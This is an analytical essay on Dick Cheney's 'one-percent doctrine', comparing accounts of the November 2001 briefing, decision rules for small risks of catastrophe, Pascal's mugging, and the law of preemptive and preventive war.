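# The one-percent doctrine and low catastrophe thresholds as pretexts for preventive attack

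## What Cheney said in November 2001 and what it was meant to settle

Under the one-percent doctrine, a government that sees a one percent chance of a catastrophic threat should respond as though the threat were certain. The American journalist Ron Suskind attributed the doctrine to Dick Cheney, vice president of the United States from 2001 to 2009. Cheney reportedly proposed it in November 2001, two months after al-Qaeda's attacks on New York and Washington, during a briefing about Pakistani nuclear scientists.

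The rule matters most when the response is a preventive attack, meaning a first strike against a danger that may arise later. A government that sincerely fears a catastrophe may need a low standard of proof to act in time, but one that wants a war for other reasons can use the same standard as a pretext, a stated reason that isn't the real one. Because so much has been based on one remark by Cheney, its wording and context matter.

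### The briefing

*The One Percent Doctrine* (Suskind, 2006) places the scene in the White House Situation Room in late November 2001. The CIA director, George Tenet, came in with a briefer to tell Cheney and the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, about a meeting in Afghanistan. That August, a few weeks before the attacks, two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists had sat around a campfire in Kandahar with Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, and his deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri.

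The senior of the two scientists, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, had spent his career in Pakistan's nuclear program. He and his colleague Chaudiri Abdul Majeed had founded a charity, Ummah Tameer-e-Nau (UTN), which did relief work in Afghanistan. The charity was alarming because the head of Libyan intelligence had told a CIA officer that UTN had once offered Libya help in building a nuclear bomb. Pakistan had detained the scientists in October, but its interrogators treated them gently and let them go home at night. The Pakistanis also gave the scientists polygraph tests, which were badly run and pointed to deception.

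Cheney said at first that he wasn't sure how to deal with what he called a "low-probability, high-impact event". When the briefer had finished, Cheney said that if there was a one percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to build a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of ...". He added that it was about "our response", and "not about our analysis, or finding a preponderance of evidence".

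In response, Rice told Tenet he would have to go to Pakistan, and he landed in Islamabad on December 1. The Pakistani president, Pervez Musharraf, doubted that al-Qaeda could produce a bomb, but he agreed to arrest both scientists and to let Americans supervise new polygraph tests. Nobody in the scene proposed an attack. The first use of the one-percent doctrine was an urgent investigation backed by diplomatic pressure, a small burden compared with the danger it addressed.

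### How far the account can be trusted

Cheney's words have been quoted in print for years, and most of those quotations trace back to Suskind. He read the passage aloud on television for PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*, and reviewers and essayists copied it from his book, so these repetitions don't independently confirm the quote.

Reviewers also noticed where Suskind's sympathies lay. Commonweal called Tenet the book's hero and said the reader sees events through his eyes. Publishers Weekly complained similarly that the story pits CIA professionals against White House ideologues. Columbia Journalism Review, discussing a different part of the book, mocked its "corny recreated conversation". Suskind told The American Prospect that he had no personal allegiance to Tenet or anyone else at the CIA. Even so, the accuracy of a verbatim quotation from a closed meeting depends on the memory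 of whoever passed it on.

Tenet (2007), who was in the room, gives a second account in *At the Center of the Storm*. He confirms the late-November briefing, the campfire and the figure of one percent, but differs on nearly everything else. In his account, President Bush was there too, and Tenet brought Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, who ran the CIA's work on terrorists and weapons of mass destruction, and an analyst he calls Kevin K. Cheney asked whether al-Qaeda had a nuclear weapon. The analyst replied that a traditional assessment would be that it probably did not, then added, "But I can't assure you they don't." Cheney answered that if there was a one percent chance that they did, "you have to pursue it as if it were true".

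The two versions differ more than they first appear to. In Suskind's, Cheney is talking about scientists helping with a weapon, and in Tenet's, about al-Qaeda already having one. The difference in verbs matters more. In Tenet's version, the lead has to be pursued as if it were true, which means investigating to find out whether it is. In Suskind's, it has to be treated as a certainty in choosing a response, which could mean bombing as well as investigating. Suskind's version also includes a remark about evidence, missing from Tenet's, which suggests that finding out doesn't matter.

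Tenet thought that others had misinterpreted Cheney. He was convinced that the vice president did not mean to ignore contrary evidence, or to apply the rule to any threat other than weapons of mass destruction in terrorist hands. This interpretation is favorable to Cheney, and Tenet had his own reputation to protect. But Tenet could have denied the remark and instead confirmed its main point, so Cheney very likely said something close to the quoted sentence. The dismissal of analysis and evidence, which later critics rely on most, comes only from Suskind's sources. Those sources may well include Tenet or his staff, in which case the two books are less independent than they seem.

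Neither account describes anyone estimating the chance at one percent. The number seems to have been a figure of speech for a small but nonzero chance.

### What investigators learned about the scientists

Mahmood was a serious engineer with odd beliefs. In *Pakistani Nuclear Scientists*, Albright and Higgins (2002) found that published accounts credited him with a pioneering role in Pakistan's uranium enrichment project. They also found that he had designed a reactor able to make enough plutonium for two or three weapons a year. He also wrote that spirits made of fire might solve the energy crisis. He left the atomic energy commission in 1999. By some reports, he was pushed out because officials worried about his talk of equipping other Islamic nations with weapon-grade material.

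Under questioning after Tenet's visit, Mahmood confirmed the August meeting. According to Tenet, Mahmood admitted giving the al-Qaeda leaders a rough, hand-drawn bomb design and telling them that the hardest part was getting the fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion. Bin Laden replied, "What if we already have the material?" Mahmood said he couldn't tell whether the question was hypothetical. Another al-Qaeda leader showed the visitors a canister that may or may not have held something radioactive. Suskind adds that Mahmood explained how to enrich uranium and warned that it would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

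On December 20, 2001, the United States put UTN and both men on its list of supporters of terrorism. Pakistani officials insisted that the pair lacked the know-how to help anyone build a bomb, and one senior member of the atomic energy commission put the chance that they had given the Taliban nuclear arms at "less than zero". Albright and Higgins note that other Pakistani officials warned reporters not to take such denials at face value. One recalled orders in the 1990s to deny that Pakistan had a weapons program, when it had already assembled bombs.

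Mahmood later told the Pakistani newspaper Dawn that he had met bin Laden to ask for money for a technical college in Kabul, and that bin Laden had turned him down. Although he remained on the American list, he said that both Americans and Pakistanis had told him privately, after 52 straight days of interrogation, that he was innocent.

Tenet concluded that the investigators had disrupted UTN early in its efforts. That seems about right, though much of the evidence comes from a man who was under heavy pressure and later told a different story. The meeting happened and probably included some talk of bombs, but nobody found a weapon or material for one. Cheney's suspicion was therefore partly true, in the loose sense that a Pakistani scientist had offered advice, and an investigation established this.

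### The rule in the years that followed

Suskind presents the remark as a standard that guided the administration for years. His next example is a meeting in mid-December 2001 about the anthrax letters that had killed five people that autumn. By then FBI investigators were leaning towards a domestic culprit. But a CIA analyst had found plans for a biological-processing facility, with a special focus on anthrax, among papers from a bombed al-Qaeda camp. Cheney called in both agencies, demanded everything they knew about a possible link, and asked the CIA, "Who do we hit first?" The officials had no target to offer, and the meeting ended with an order to share information.

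In his narration, Suskind calls this an application of the one percent rule, but Cheney doesn't invoke the rule in the scene. Suskind also makes the larger claim, again as narrator, that the rule lay behind the planning for the invasion of Iraq.

Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher who discussed the rule in the London Review of Books in 2008, took another case from Suskind's book. American officials came to suspect that al-Qaeda was hiding the coordinates of targets inside digital images. Because analysts believed they had extracted messages from the images, soldiers filled Grand Central Station in New York at various times in 2003 and the government raised its public threat level. The suspicion turned out to be almost entirely unfounded.

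Tenet's memoir offers better evidence of how officials treated weak leads, because he describes the practice without trying to prove that a doctrine existed. After unsubstantiated rumors that someone had smuggled a small nuclear device into the country, the Department of Energy quietly sent detection equipment to New York. A captured al-Qaeda trainer added to the alarm with a story about canisters of nuclear material, which he later recanted. For a time the president and vice president avoided being in the same place. Officials could take these precautions without believing the rumors, and both took fairly few resources.

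The rule did not bind the president in deciding whether to bomb. In 2007 Cheney urged an American strike on a reactor in Syria, and Bush declined. According to Bangor Daily News' *The lesson Cheney didn't learn* (2011), the CIA director had already told the meeting, with high confidence, that the building was a reactor. The odds that it was one were therefore far above one percent.

The evidence only partly supports the claim that "one percent" became the working standard of American policy. The claim fits well with how officials chased leads about terrorists and nuclear weapons. But the idea that it was also the standard for using force is mostly Suskind's interpretation of decisions that had several possible causes.

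### The problem the rule answered

Whatever its faults as reasoning, the rule responded to a real difficulty. Intelligence about a rare catastrophe seldom meets the "preponderance of evidence" standard used in American civil courts, which requires that a claim be more likely true than not. Terrorist groups hide their work, and al-Qaeda kept its weapons projects in separate compartments. Detainees made alarming claims to interrogators and then retracted them. Sellers of nuclear material were often swindlers, as al-Qaeda had learned. Governments that might have settled the matter had reasons to keep quiet. Tenet writes that when the CIA asked Russia about reports of missing material, the Russians took careful notes and answered almost nothing.

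Part of the difficulty is that threats without precedent are hard to judge. Mowatt-Larssen (2010) argues in *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* that analysts using conventional methods might well have dismissed the September 11 plot as too elaborate to happen. He thinks the usual bias in this field is to treat a lack of information as a lack of threat. According to Suskind, Tenet told Mowatt-Larssen a month after the attacks to get so far ahead of the evidence that he would sometimes be wrong, because intelligence failures came from failing to anticipate.

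Even in hindsight, it can be hard to tell whether a warning was justified. In June 2003 the United States reported to the United Nations a "high probability" that al-Qaeda would attempt an attack with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within two years. No such attack came. Mowatt-Larssen asks whether officials had exaggerated the threat, the assessment was mistaken, or someone had stopped the attackers. We can't tell which from the absence of an attack alone.

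A smoke alarm is a simpler example with the same structure. Suppose a house has a fire on one night in 10,000. This is the prior probability, meaning how likely a threat is judged to be before new evidence arrives. Suppose the alarm sounds on 99 percent of nights with a fire and on one percent of nights without. Over a million nights, there will be 100 fires, and the alarm will sound for 99 of them. It will also sound on 9,999 of the 999,900 nights without a fire. When the alarm sounds, the chance of a real fire is therefore 99 in 10,098, or just under one percent. The chance is this low, even with a good alarm, because fires are rare.

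Getting up when nothing is burning is a false alarm, which means acting against a threat that does not exist. Staying in bed while the house burns is a miss, which means failing to act against a threat that does exist. The threshold is the probability that a threat must exceed for a rule to permit a given action. An owner who got up only when a fire was more likely than not would stay in bed for all 99 of those alarms, unless there was also a smell of smoke. With a threshold of half a percent, the owner gets up for every one of them and makes about a hundred wasted trips downstairs for each real fire. Most people would accept that many wasted trips, because each takes only a few minutes and a miss may kill someone.

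This intuition lies behind Cheney's remark, and it is a sound reason to get out of bed when there is a one percent chance of fire. Few owners would let firefighters cut through the roof on the same chance. Tenet's version of the remark supports going downstairs to look, while Suskind's seems to support cutting through the roof as well. Whether one small probability can justify both actions depends on how much harm each does when the alarm is false.

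The rule would have settled the argument between Cheney and analysts like Kevin K. by making it irrelevant. If a one percent chance is enough to justify action, officials don't have to wait while experts debate whether the true figure is five percent or forty.

The same question has returned with artificial intelligence. Some strategists argue that governments should be ready to sabotage or even bomb a rival state's AI program before it produces artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, or superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all of them. They fear what the rival could do with either. A government weighing such an attack would probably have to decide as Cheney did, on partial evidence about a disaster that has never happened.

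## Why a one percent chance is not a certainty

In the smoke alarm example, an owner who followed Suskind's version of Cheney's remark would cut through the roof on a one percent chance of fire. Few people would agree with doing that, yet most of the steps in the argument are reasonable.

### The argument step by step

Applied to an attack, the argument goes like this:

1. There is at least a one percent chance that a certain threat exists.
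2. If the threat exists and nobody stops it, it will end in catastrophe.
3. If officials knew that the threat existed, they would be right to attack.
4. When the chance of a catastrophic threat is at least one percent, officials should respond as they would if they knew that it existed.

If all four statements are true, officials should attack. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to reject a premise.

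The first premise is usually hard to deny, because outsiders can rarely be more than 99 percent sure that a suspect has no hidden weapons program.

The second premise omits several steps. In Suskind's account, the one percent was the chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to build a weapon. Al-Qaeda would still have had to get the uranium or plutonium, finish a bomb and bring it to a city undetected. If one such effort in ten succeeded, a one percent chance of help would mean a one in a thousand chance of an explosion.

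Whether the third premise holds depends on the action. In *Precaution Against Terrorism* (2006), the terrorism scholar Stern and the law professor Wiener point out that establishing that a threat is real doesn't settle what to do, though people argue as if it did, because acting has drawbacks and dangers of its own. A government may know that a hostile state has nuclear missiles and still be right not to attack it. An uncertain threat can also be bad enough to justify a response.

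The fourth premise is the one-percent doctrine. Waldron described in the London Review of Books how it changes decisions. Officials normally reason, "If X has happened, then we need to do Y", so they try to find out whether X has happened. Under the doctrine, the smallest significant chance of X is enough for them to do Y, which removes most of the reason to investigate. Only evidence that pushed the chance below one percent could change the decision, and such evidence is very hard to get.

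Waldron's main example is torture. Some opponents of torture make an exception for a prisoner who knows the location of a ticking nuclear bomb. The exception assumes that there is a bomb, that the prisoner knows where it is, and that officers could reach it in time if he talked. If each assumption independently has a one in four chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 1 in 64, or about 1.6 percent. Under the doctrine, that is enough to treat all three as certain, so an exception that people made for an almost imaginary case now covers real prisoners.

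### Four rules for small chances

The one-percent doctrine is easy to mistake for a more familiar rule. There are at least four rules for responding to a small chance of disaster, and they can lead to opposite decisions.

The most common way to account for a small chance of catastrophe is to multiply the harm by its probability. Stern and Wiener give the example of an attack that would kill 500,000 people and has a one percent chance of happening each year. The expected loss is 5,000 deaths a year, which is a serious concern. They would give the attack extra weight because people seem to mind one mass disaster more than the same number of scattered deaths.

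The one-percent doctrine treats a one percent chance as a certainty. An attack that would kill 500,000 people therefore counts as 500,000 expected deaths instead of 5,000. Yet a threat with a 0.9 percent chance doesn't trigger the rule. A decision about war could therefore depend on the difference between 0.9 percent and 1.1 percent, which no intelligence agency can measure.

Decision theorists use the term maximin for choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, however unlikely that outcome is. Cheney's one-percent doctrine, by contrast, sets a minimum probability. *When dealing with global warming, the size of the risk matters*, by the economist Gernot Wagner, describes strangelets, particles that might set off a chain reaction and crush the Earth into a dense ball. It gives upper bounds on the chance that colliders will cause this, ranging from 0.002 percent a year down to 0.0000000002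 percent. Someone using maximin would shut the colliders down, while someone following the one-percent doctrine would leave them running.

Maximin is most tempting when nobody can put a number on the chance of the worst case, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein sees the appeal but finds serious problems with maximin wherever removing the worst case would impose high costs, give up large benefits or create new risks of unknown size, all of which war can do.

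The precautionary principle comes from environmental law and has mild and strong forms. The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a mild one, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. That fits well enough with weighing harm by probability. The strong form shifts the burden of proof, so a company that wants to sell a chemical has to show that it is safe.

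Stern and Wiener argue that the Bush administration applied the strong form to terrorism. They compare two remarks from 2002. Bush said, "If we wait for threats to fully materialize, we will have waited too long." Margot Wallström, the European Union's environment commissioner, said, "If you smell smoke, you don't wait until your house is burning down." The administration also held that Saddam Hussein had to prove that Iraq had no banned weapons. This was difficult because disclosing some weapons would have raised suspicions about others, and denying he had any would have looked like stonewalling. David Runciman, in the London Review of Books (2004), described Tony Blair's case for the war in the same terms.

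The comparison between preventive war and the precautionary principle is awkward for both political sides. The official in charge of Bush's regulatory policy had called the principle "a mythical concept, perhaps like a unicorn", while many European Greens who defended it for food and chemicals wanted firm findings before a war. Stern and Wiener also report Olivier Godard's objection that the Iraq war doesn't fit the more careful versions of the principle, which require proportionality and a comparison of costs and benefits. They reply that the war fits the aggressive versions, and this seems right.

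Even the aggressive versions leave a suspect one way to avoid attack, which is to prove its innocence. Under the one-percent doctrine, the suspect would have to make its accuser, the state proposing to act on the alleged threat, more than 99 percent sure of its innocence. In practice, this may be hopeless.

### Where the threshold lies

Suppose that a catastrophe would do 10,000 units of harm, in whatever unit a government uses to compare deaths, money and other losses. The chance that the threat exists is one percent, so doing nothing has an expected cost of 100. Suppose also that some action would remove the threat completely, and would cost the same whether or not the threat turned out to be real. Taking the action beats doing nothing when

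p × H > C, or equivalently p > C / H,

where p is the probability of the threat, H the harm averted and C the cost of acting. The threshold is the cost of acting divided by the harm averted. This is a stakes-sensitive threshold, meaning one that falls as the harm feared grows relative to the cost of acting.

If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 10,000 units, a preventive measure that causes a loss of 20, perhaps an urgent investigation with some diplomatic pressure, is worthwhile when the chance of catastrophe is above 20 / 10,000, or 0.2 percent. At one percent, the measure averts an expected loss of 100 units, for an average net saving of 80. A war that causes a loss of 500 units has a threshold of 5 percent. At one percent, the loss from the war is five times the expected loss it averts.

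Wars can also cause disasters of their own. Stern and Wiener's method accounts for this by weighing the reduction in the target risk, plus any side benefits, against the costs plus any new risks. If the war has a 2 percent chance of causing an equally large catastrophe, its expected cost rises by 200, from 500 to 700, and the threshold rises to 7 percent.

| Action | Threshold | Weighing harm by probability, at 1% | One-percent doctrine | Worst case alone |
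|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure costing 20 | 0.2% | Act | Act | Act |
| War costing 500 | 5% | Don't act | Act | Act |
| Same war, with a 2% chance of an equal catastrophe | 7% | Don't act | Act | Don't act |

Treating one percent as certainty means going to war in both cases, because 10,000 is far more than 500 or 700. Someone who chose by the worst case alone would switch from war to doing nothing in the last row, where the worst outcome of war is a loss of 10,500, compared with 10,000 from doing nothing.

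Of the 7 percent, 5 percentage points come from the war's ordinary harm, and this part shrinks towards zero as the feared harm grows. The other 2 points come from the chance that the war itself brings on something equally bad. This part doesn't shrink, because a bigger catastrophe increases the harm the war might cause in proportion to the harm it might prevent. So a one percent chance of the threat, however terrible, can't justify a war that carries this 2 percent risk.

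The simple formula also makes drastic action look better than it is by comparing the war only with doing nothing. Suppose the measure costing 20 units would remove 80 percent of the threat. The war would cost 480 units more, and its only added benefit would be to remove the remaining 20 percent, which is worth 2,000 units if the threat is real. War is then preferable only if the probability that the threat is real exceeds 480 / 2,000, or 24 percent, even before counting the danger that the war will backfire.

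All of these numbers are invented, and real ones are hard to estimate. According to Stern and Wiener, the economist William Nordhaus estimated before the invasion of Iraq that the war would cost $99 billion over a decade if it went well and about $1.9 trillion if it went badly. If the feared harm is the same in both cases, the threshold is about 19 times as high in the bad case. This uncertainty gives a dishonest accuser a lot of room to choose convenient figures, but it is also a problem for an honest one.

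Waldron, reviewing *Worst-Case Scenarios* (Sunstein, 2007), complained that it said too little about how costs and harms fall on different people. In preventive war, this distribution can change whether an attack seems justified. On the lower of two counts that Stern and Wiener give, about 13 civilians had died in Iraq by mid-2005 for each American soldier killed. If 400 of the war's 500 units of harm fall on foreigners, and the attacking government counts only the 100 that fall on its own side, its threshold for attacking drops from 5 percent to one percent.

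### A hundred suspects

If there are 100 independent suspicions of this kind, each with a one percent chance of being right, on average one is right and 99 are false alarms. There is a 37 percent chance that all 100 are false alarms.

A government that followed the doctrine would act as if all 100 suspects were real threats. Fighting 100 wars at 500 each would cost 50,000 to avert an expected harm of 10,000. If each war also had a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the wars would cause two catastrophes on average while preventing one. Taking the measure that costs 20 against every suspect would be worthwhile, because it would cost only 2,000 in total.

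Because the suspects are all alike, the expected loss is the same for each war. Fighting one war instead of 100 makes the total loss smaller but does not turn it into a gain, so a defender could not justify the war by saying that it is the only one proposed.

The number 100 may be too low. In *Who's Counting* (2006), the mathematician John Allen Paulos worries about how many threats people will wrongly judge to meet the one percent threshold. He imagines a doctor whose patient has had a sore throat and fatigue for months. The doctor puts the chance of cancer at one percent or more and orders chemotherapy at once because further tests would take too long. Any real doctor would order the tests, which are cheap and do little harm to patients who turn out to be well.

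Since no government can treat every one-percent threat as certain, officials have to choose among them. The blogger Anonymous Liberal (2006) complained in *Applying the "One Percent Doctrine" in a Vacuum* that the Bush administration had invaded Iraq while inspecting very few of the shipping containers that might carry a bomb into the country. The administration may have had its reasons, but they can't have come from the doctrine. If 100 suspects meet the standard and a government attacks one, something other than the standard explains the choice. It could be a sensible consideration, such as which suspect is easiest to disarm, or a motive the government would rather not mention.

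### The dangers of acting

The doctrine also fails when officials apply it to their own plans. If a one percent chance of catastrophe counts as a certainty, so does a two percent chance that the war will cause one. The war in the example then brings a loss of 500 plus a certain 10,000. The doctrine therefore forbids both going to war and doing nothing, since the original threat still counts as a certainty.

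Sunstein makes this argument in general form in *Worst-Case Scenarios*. He imagines a universal one-percent doctrine that forbids any action with a one percent chance of significant harm, and predicts that it would cause paralysis because it would forbid so much. A post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, *Quick Note on Sunstein and the Precautionary Principle*, quotes his verdict that the precautionary principle "condemns the very steps that it requires". He had in mind medicines and genetically modified crops, where people can die waiting for a product that would have saved them. The problem is even clearer in war, where Stern and Wiener warn that the invasion of Iraq could draw new recruits to al-Qaeda and may have pushed Iran and North Korea to speed up their nuclear programs to deter an American attack.

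Applying the doctrine only to threats from enemies would remove the contradiction. Tenet believed that Cheney meant it only for terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, and on that reading the dangers of American action keep their ordinary probabilities. But a defender of this version would have to explain why a one percent chance of dying in a terrorist attack should count a hundred times as much as a one percent chance of dying in the war that follows. Governments may well owe their citizens special protection against attack, but many of the people endangered by a badly judged war are those same citizens.

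### When a small chance is reason enough

Cheney's defenders can fairly reply that people often act on small chances, and should. Paulos himself says that doctors routinely vaccinate against diseases that a patient has much less than a one percent chance of catching. Despite his criticism, Sunstein accepts in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that governments shouldn't wait until harm is certain to regulate, and that even a low risk may justify regulation.

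Wagner also considers asteroids, noting that one large enough to end civilization arrives every 50 to 100 million years. If it killed all eight billion people alive, that would average 80 to 160 expected deaths a year, and he thinks governments should clearly spend the $2 billion to $3 billion needed to test a way to deflect one. He says Cheney would have been just as wrong to call one percent "basically zero".

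A more interesting defense treats the exaggeration as a useful correction. Sunstein (2006) argues in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* that people sometimes underestimate how much a catastrophic loss matters even when it is unlikely. He adds that politicians put off precautions when the burdens come now and the benefits much later. If officials habitually round one percent down to zero, a rule that makes them round up might do some good.

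The one-percent doctrine was badly timed. Stern and Wiener agree that people tend to neglect rare disasters they haven't experienced. Once a disaster has happened, though, it is vivid in people's minds, and they overestimate the chance of another. A rule that corrected for neglect would have been most useful in the summer of 2001. By late November, American officials were probably overestimating the risk.

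These examples support a threshold for action that varies with the stakes, not the one-percent doctrine. Vaccines and asteroid tests are worth buying because they cost little compared with the harm they prevent. The same reasoning would have justified sending Tenet to Islamabad on much less than a one percent chance. It would not have justified bombing anyone on that evidence, unless bombing would have done almost as little harm as the trip.

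But if the threshold falls as the stakes rise, even a tiny probability of a large enough harm seems to justify almost anything.

### A doomsday weapon in Germany

Olle Häggström, a Swedish professor of mathematical statistics, describes such a case in his book *Here Be Dragons* (2016). The head of the CIA tells the president that there is credible evidence that a lunatic in Germany is building a doomsday weapon to wipe out humanity. The lunatic has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, and nobody knows who or where he is. Häggström asks whether the president should destroy Germany with nuclear weapons.

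Häggström was responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that even a minuscule reduction in the risk of human extinction can matter more than saving a million lives. If the president counts only people now alive, killing about 84 million Germans to protect 8.2 billion people would save more lives than it takes, on average, only if the chance of extinction were above roughly one percent. The actual chance is 10,000 times lower than that. But if the president also counts future people, and thinks there may be a million of them for every person alive today, the threshold falls to about one in 100 million, which is far below the actual chance.

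Häggström first answers that destroying Germany would upset international politics enough to raise the risk of extinction through nuclear war by more than one in a million. If he is right, counting future people can't justify the attack, for the same reason that a larger catastrophe couldn't justify the war in the earlier example. Future people have as much to lose from the attack as from the lunatic. But this answer depends on the president estimating the side effects honestly and well, and Häggström doubts that world leaders would. In the end, he holds that some acts are wrong however much future value is at stake.

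Haydn Belfield, in *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, calls such cases a classic objection to every theory that judges acts by their consequences. He notes that defenders of these theories can dispute the hypothetical or point out that rival theories sometimes approve equally terrible acts. Häggström supports longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, and he resents critics quoting his example as if he didn't, according to *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*.

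The one-percent doctrine would not require attacking Germany in the original story, where the threat is one in a million, but it would if the chance were one percent. By coincidence, one percent is also about where the ordinary threshold lies when only living people count, before allowing for side effects or the option of asking the German police to look for the man. Many people would still refuse to attack. Since the arithmetic no longer decides the question, their objection must be to killing 84 million innocent people on a suspicion.

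### Pascal's mugging

Bostrom also wrote the best-known version of a puzzle about tiny chances of enormous rewards. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published the puzzle in 2007, and Bostrom's dialogue followed in 2009. An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises him, say, 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. Pascal doesn't believe him, but if he gives the promise even a one in ten quadrillion chance of being true, the expected reward is 100 happy days, which is worth more than the wallet. The mugger can raise the offer if Pascal lowers the probability.

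One reply is that the absurd possibilities cancel out. Johnson (2023), in *Re: Pascal's Mugging*, says that Pascal has no more reason to expect 1,000 quadrillion happy days after paying the mugger than as many miserable ones. This reply works against a stranger with no evidence, but less well against the head of the CIA, who has some evidence, or against a report that nuclear scientists have met bin Laden.

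Another reply is to ignore any probability below a certain floor, but Anders Sandberg's *My adventures in demonology* shows how awkward it is to choose one. For experiments that could destroy the world, a floor of one in ten billion might seem right because any risk below it means less than one expected death. If the calculation also includes all the future people who might never live, the floor would have to be lower than one in 10^46, which would exclude almost nothing.

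It's also reasonable to distrust the estimates. A guess about a huge and unfamiliar harm rests on little evidence, so it may be wrong by a lot. Someone who looks through many such guesses and acts on the most alarming will usually have picked one that is too high. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* similarly argues that the more speculative a project to do good is, the more it will tend to fall short of its estimated benefits. This gives officials a reason to discount the threats with the largest claimed harms and the thinnest evidence, though it doesn't establish how large the discount should be.

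Some people accept the conclusion and would pay the mugger. According to the EA Forum, a site for people interested in effective altruism, they reason that human brains can't properly represent very large or very small numbers, so the feeling that paying is absurd may not be reliable.

Finally, many people deny that real dangers resemble the mugging. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* observes that people routinely insure or protect themselves against one-in-a-million risks. Cheney's one percent is 10,000 times larger. Belfield cites an estimate of one in six for the risk of a catastrophe this century that destroys humanity's long-term potential. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people who work on AI safety give answers like 10, 20 or 50 percent when asked about the chance of extinction within a decade.

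This is a good answer to the charge of chasing tiny probabilities, and it applies to Cheney too. But it makes the worry about violence worse, because a 10 percent chance is above both the 5 percent and 7 percent thresholds in the example. Anyone who believes the higher figures therefore has a stronger case for drastic action than Häggström's president did.

The mugging still resembles real accusations in that the person who wants something also says how much is at stake. The mugger decides how large a reward to promise for the wallet, and a government that wants a war can raise its estimate of the catastrophe whenever doubts about the evidence grow.

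## Preemption, prevention and the 2002 National Security Strategy

Under a stakes-sensitive threshold, a government needs less evidence to act when the catastrophe it alleges is larger. The usual reading of international law does not lower the standard for larger threats. A government that wants to strike first has to show that an attack on it is about to happen, a requirement lawyers call imminence. The Bush administration proposed adapting this requirement to modern weapons in September 2002, when it published its National Security Strategy, the document in which a president sets out security policy for Congress.

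### The strike of June 1967

A preemptive attack is a first strike against an enemy that is about to attack, whereas a preventive attack targets a more distant danger. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a chapter in a handbook on the law governing the use of force, places such attacks on a scale according to how near the threat is in time. Towards the preventive end, a state fears a serious attack but does not know when or where it may come.

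The usual example of preemption is Israel's attack on Egypt on June 5, 1967. In the previous three weeks, Egypt had expelled UN peacekeepers from the Sinai desert, massed troops there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Israeli aircraft destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground. A US military news report on the 2002 strategy, DVIDS's *U.S. National Security Strategy Based on American Values*, called the attack a classic case of preemption. Even some lawyers who take a narrow view of first strikes accept this one. Chatham House's *With Iran attacks, President Trump is making the use of force* (2026) says it was justified because Egypt was preparing a large and imminent attack.

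Whether Egypt was about to attack is less certain. Menachem Begin, who was in the Israeli cabinet in June 1967, said as prime minister in 1982 that the Egyptian troop concentrations did not prove President Nasser was about to attack, and that Israel had decided to attack him. On the morning of the strike, Israel's delegate falsely told the UN Security Council that Egyptian columns had moved first.

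The American philosopher Michael Walzer defended Israel's 1967 strike on Egypt in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), though he doubted that Egypt had meant to start a war. He required a manifest intent to injure, enough active preparation to make that intent dangerous, and a situation in which waiting would greatly magnify the risk. Egypt's threats, its army in Sinai and its blockade met the first two conditions. The third was met because Israel had called up its reservists and couldn't keep them mobilized for long.

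If Walzer is right, the strike could have been preemptive even if no attack was coming, because the evidence available at the time pointed to one soon. Much of that evidence was public, so governments outside the quarrel could see the troops and the closed strait for themselves.

### The Caroline and Article 51

The classic statement of the imminence requirement comes from a border incident. In 1837 rebels against British rule in Canada, many of them Americans, were camped near the Niagara River, and an American steamer, the *Caroline*, was bringing them arms and supplies. On the night of December 29, Canadian militia crossed to the American shore, set the ship on fire and let the current carry it over Niagara Falls. Probably one American died. Waxman (2018) writes in *The 'Caroline' Affair in the Evolving International Law of Self-Defense* that the quarrel brought Britain and the United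 States close to war several times over the next few years.

In April 1841 the American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote to the British minister in Washington, Henry Fox, that Britain would have to show a necessity of self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that the militia had done nothing unreasonable or excessive. According to the excerpt in *A Return to the Caroline Correspondence, 1838–1842* (2017), Britain had to establish that a warning to the people on board would have been useless, that the militia couldn't have waited for daylight, and that seizing the ship would not have been enough. Webster did not believe that any such necessity had existed. Lord Ashburton, who came from London to settle the dispute, accepted the standard in 1842, though he and Webster still disagreed about the facts.

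*The Merits of the Case*, a chapter by the Canadian law professor Craig Forcese, sorts Webster's demands into necessity, proportionality and imminence, and finds it hard to fault the Canadians on any of them. But the raid is an odd precedent for striking first, because the rebels had already occupied a piece of Canadian territory and shelled the Canadian mainland from it. The militia were trying to weaken an attack that had begun weeks before. Waxman admits to having described the case wrongly. The formula's authority therefore comes from the lawyers and governments that kept citing it, and they could in principle agree on a different one.

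The UN Charter of 1945 bans force between states, with two exceptions. The Security Council can authorize it, and Article 51 preserves an "inherent right" of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". A state that uses this right must report to the Council immediately. Read literally, Article 51 allows no first strike.

*Principles of International Law on the Use of Force by States* (Wilmshurst, 2005), which drew on the views of a group of British academics and practitioners, reports that many lawyers, though not all, accept a right to avert an imminent attack. The disagreement is limited because many who read the UN Charter literally think an attack has begun once the enemy's preparations are well advanced. Neither side accepts force against a threat that has yet to emerge.

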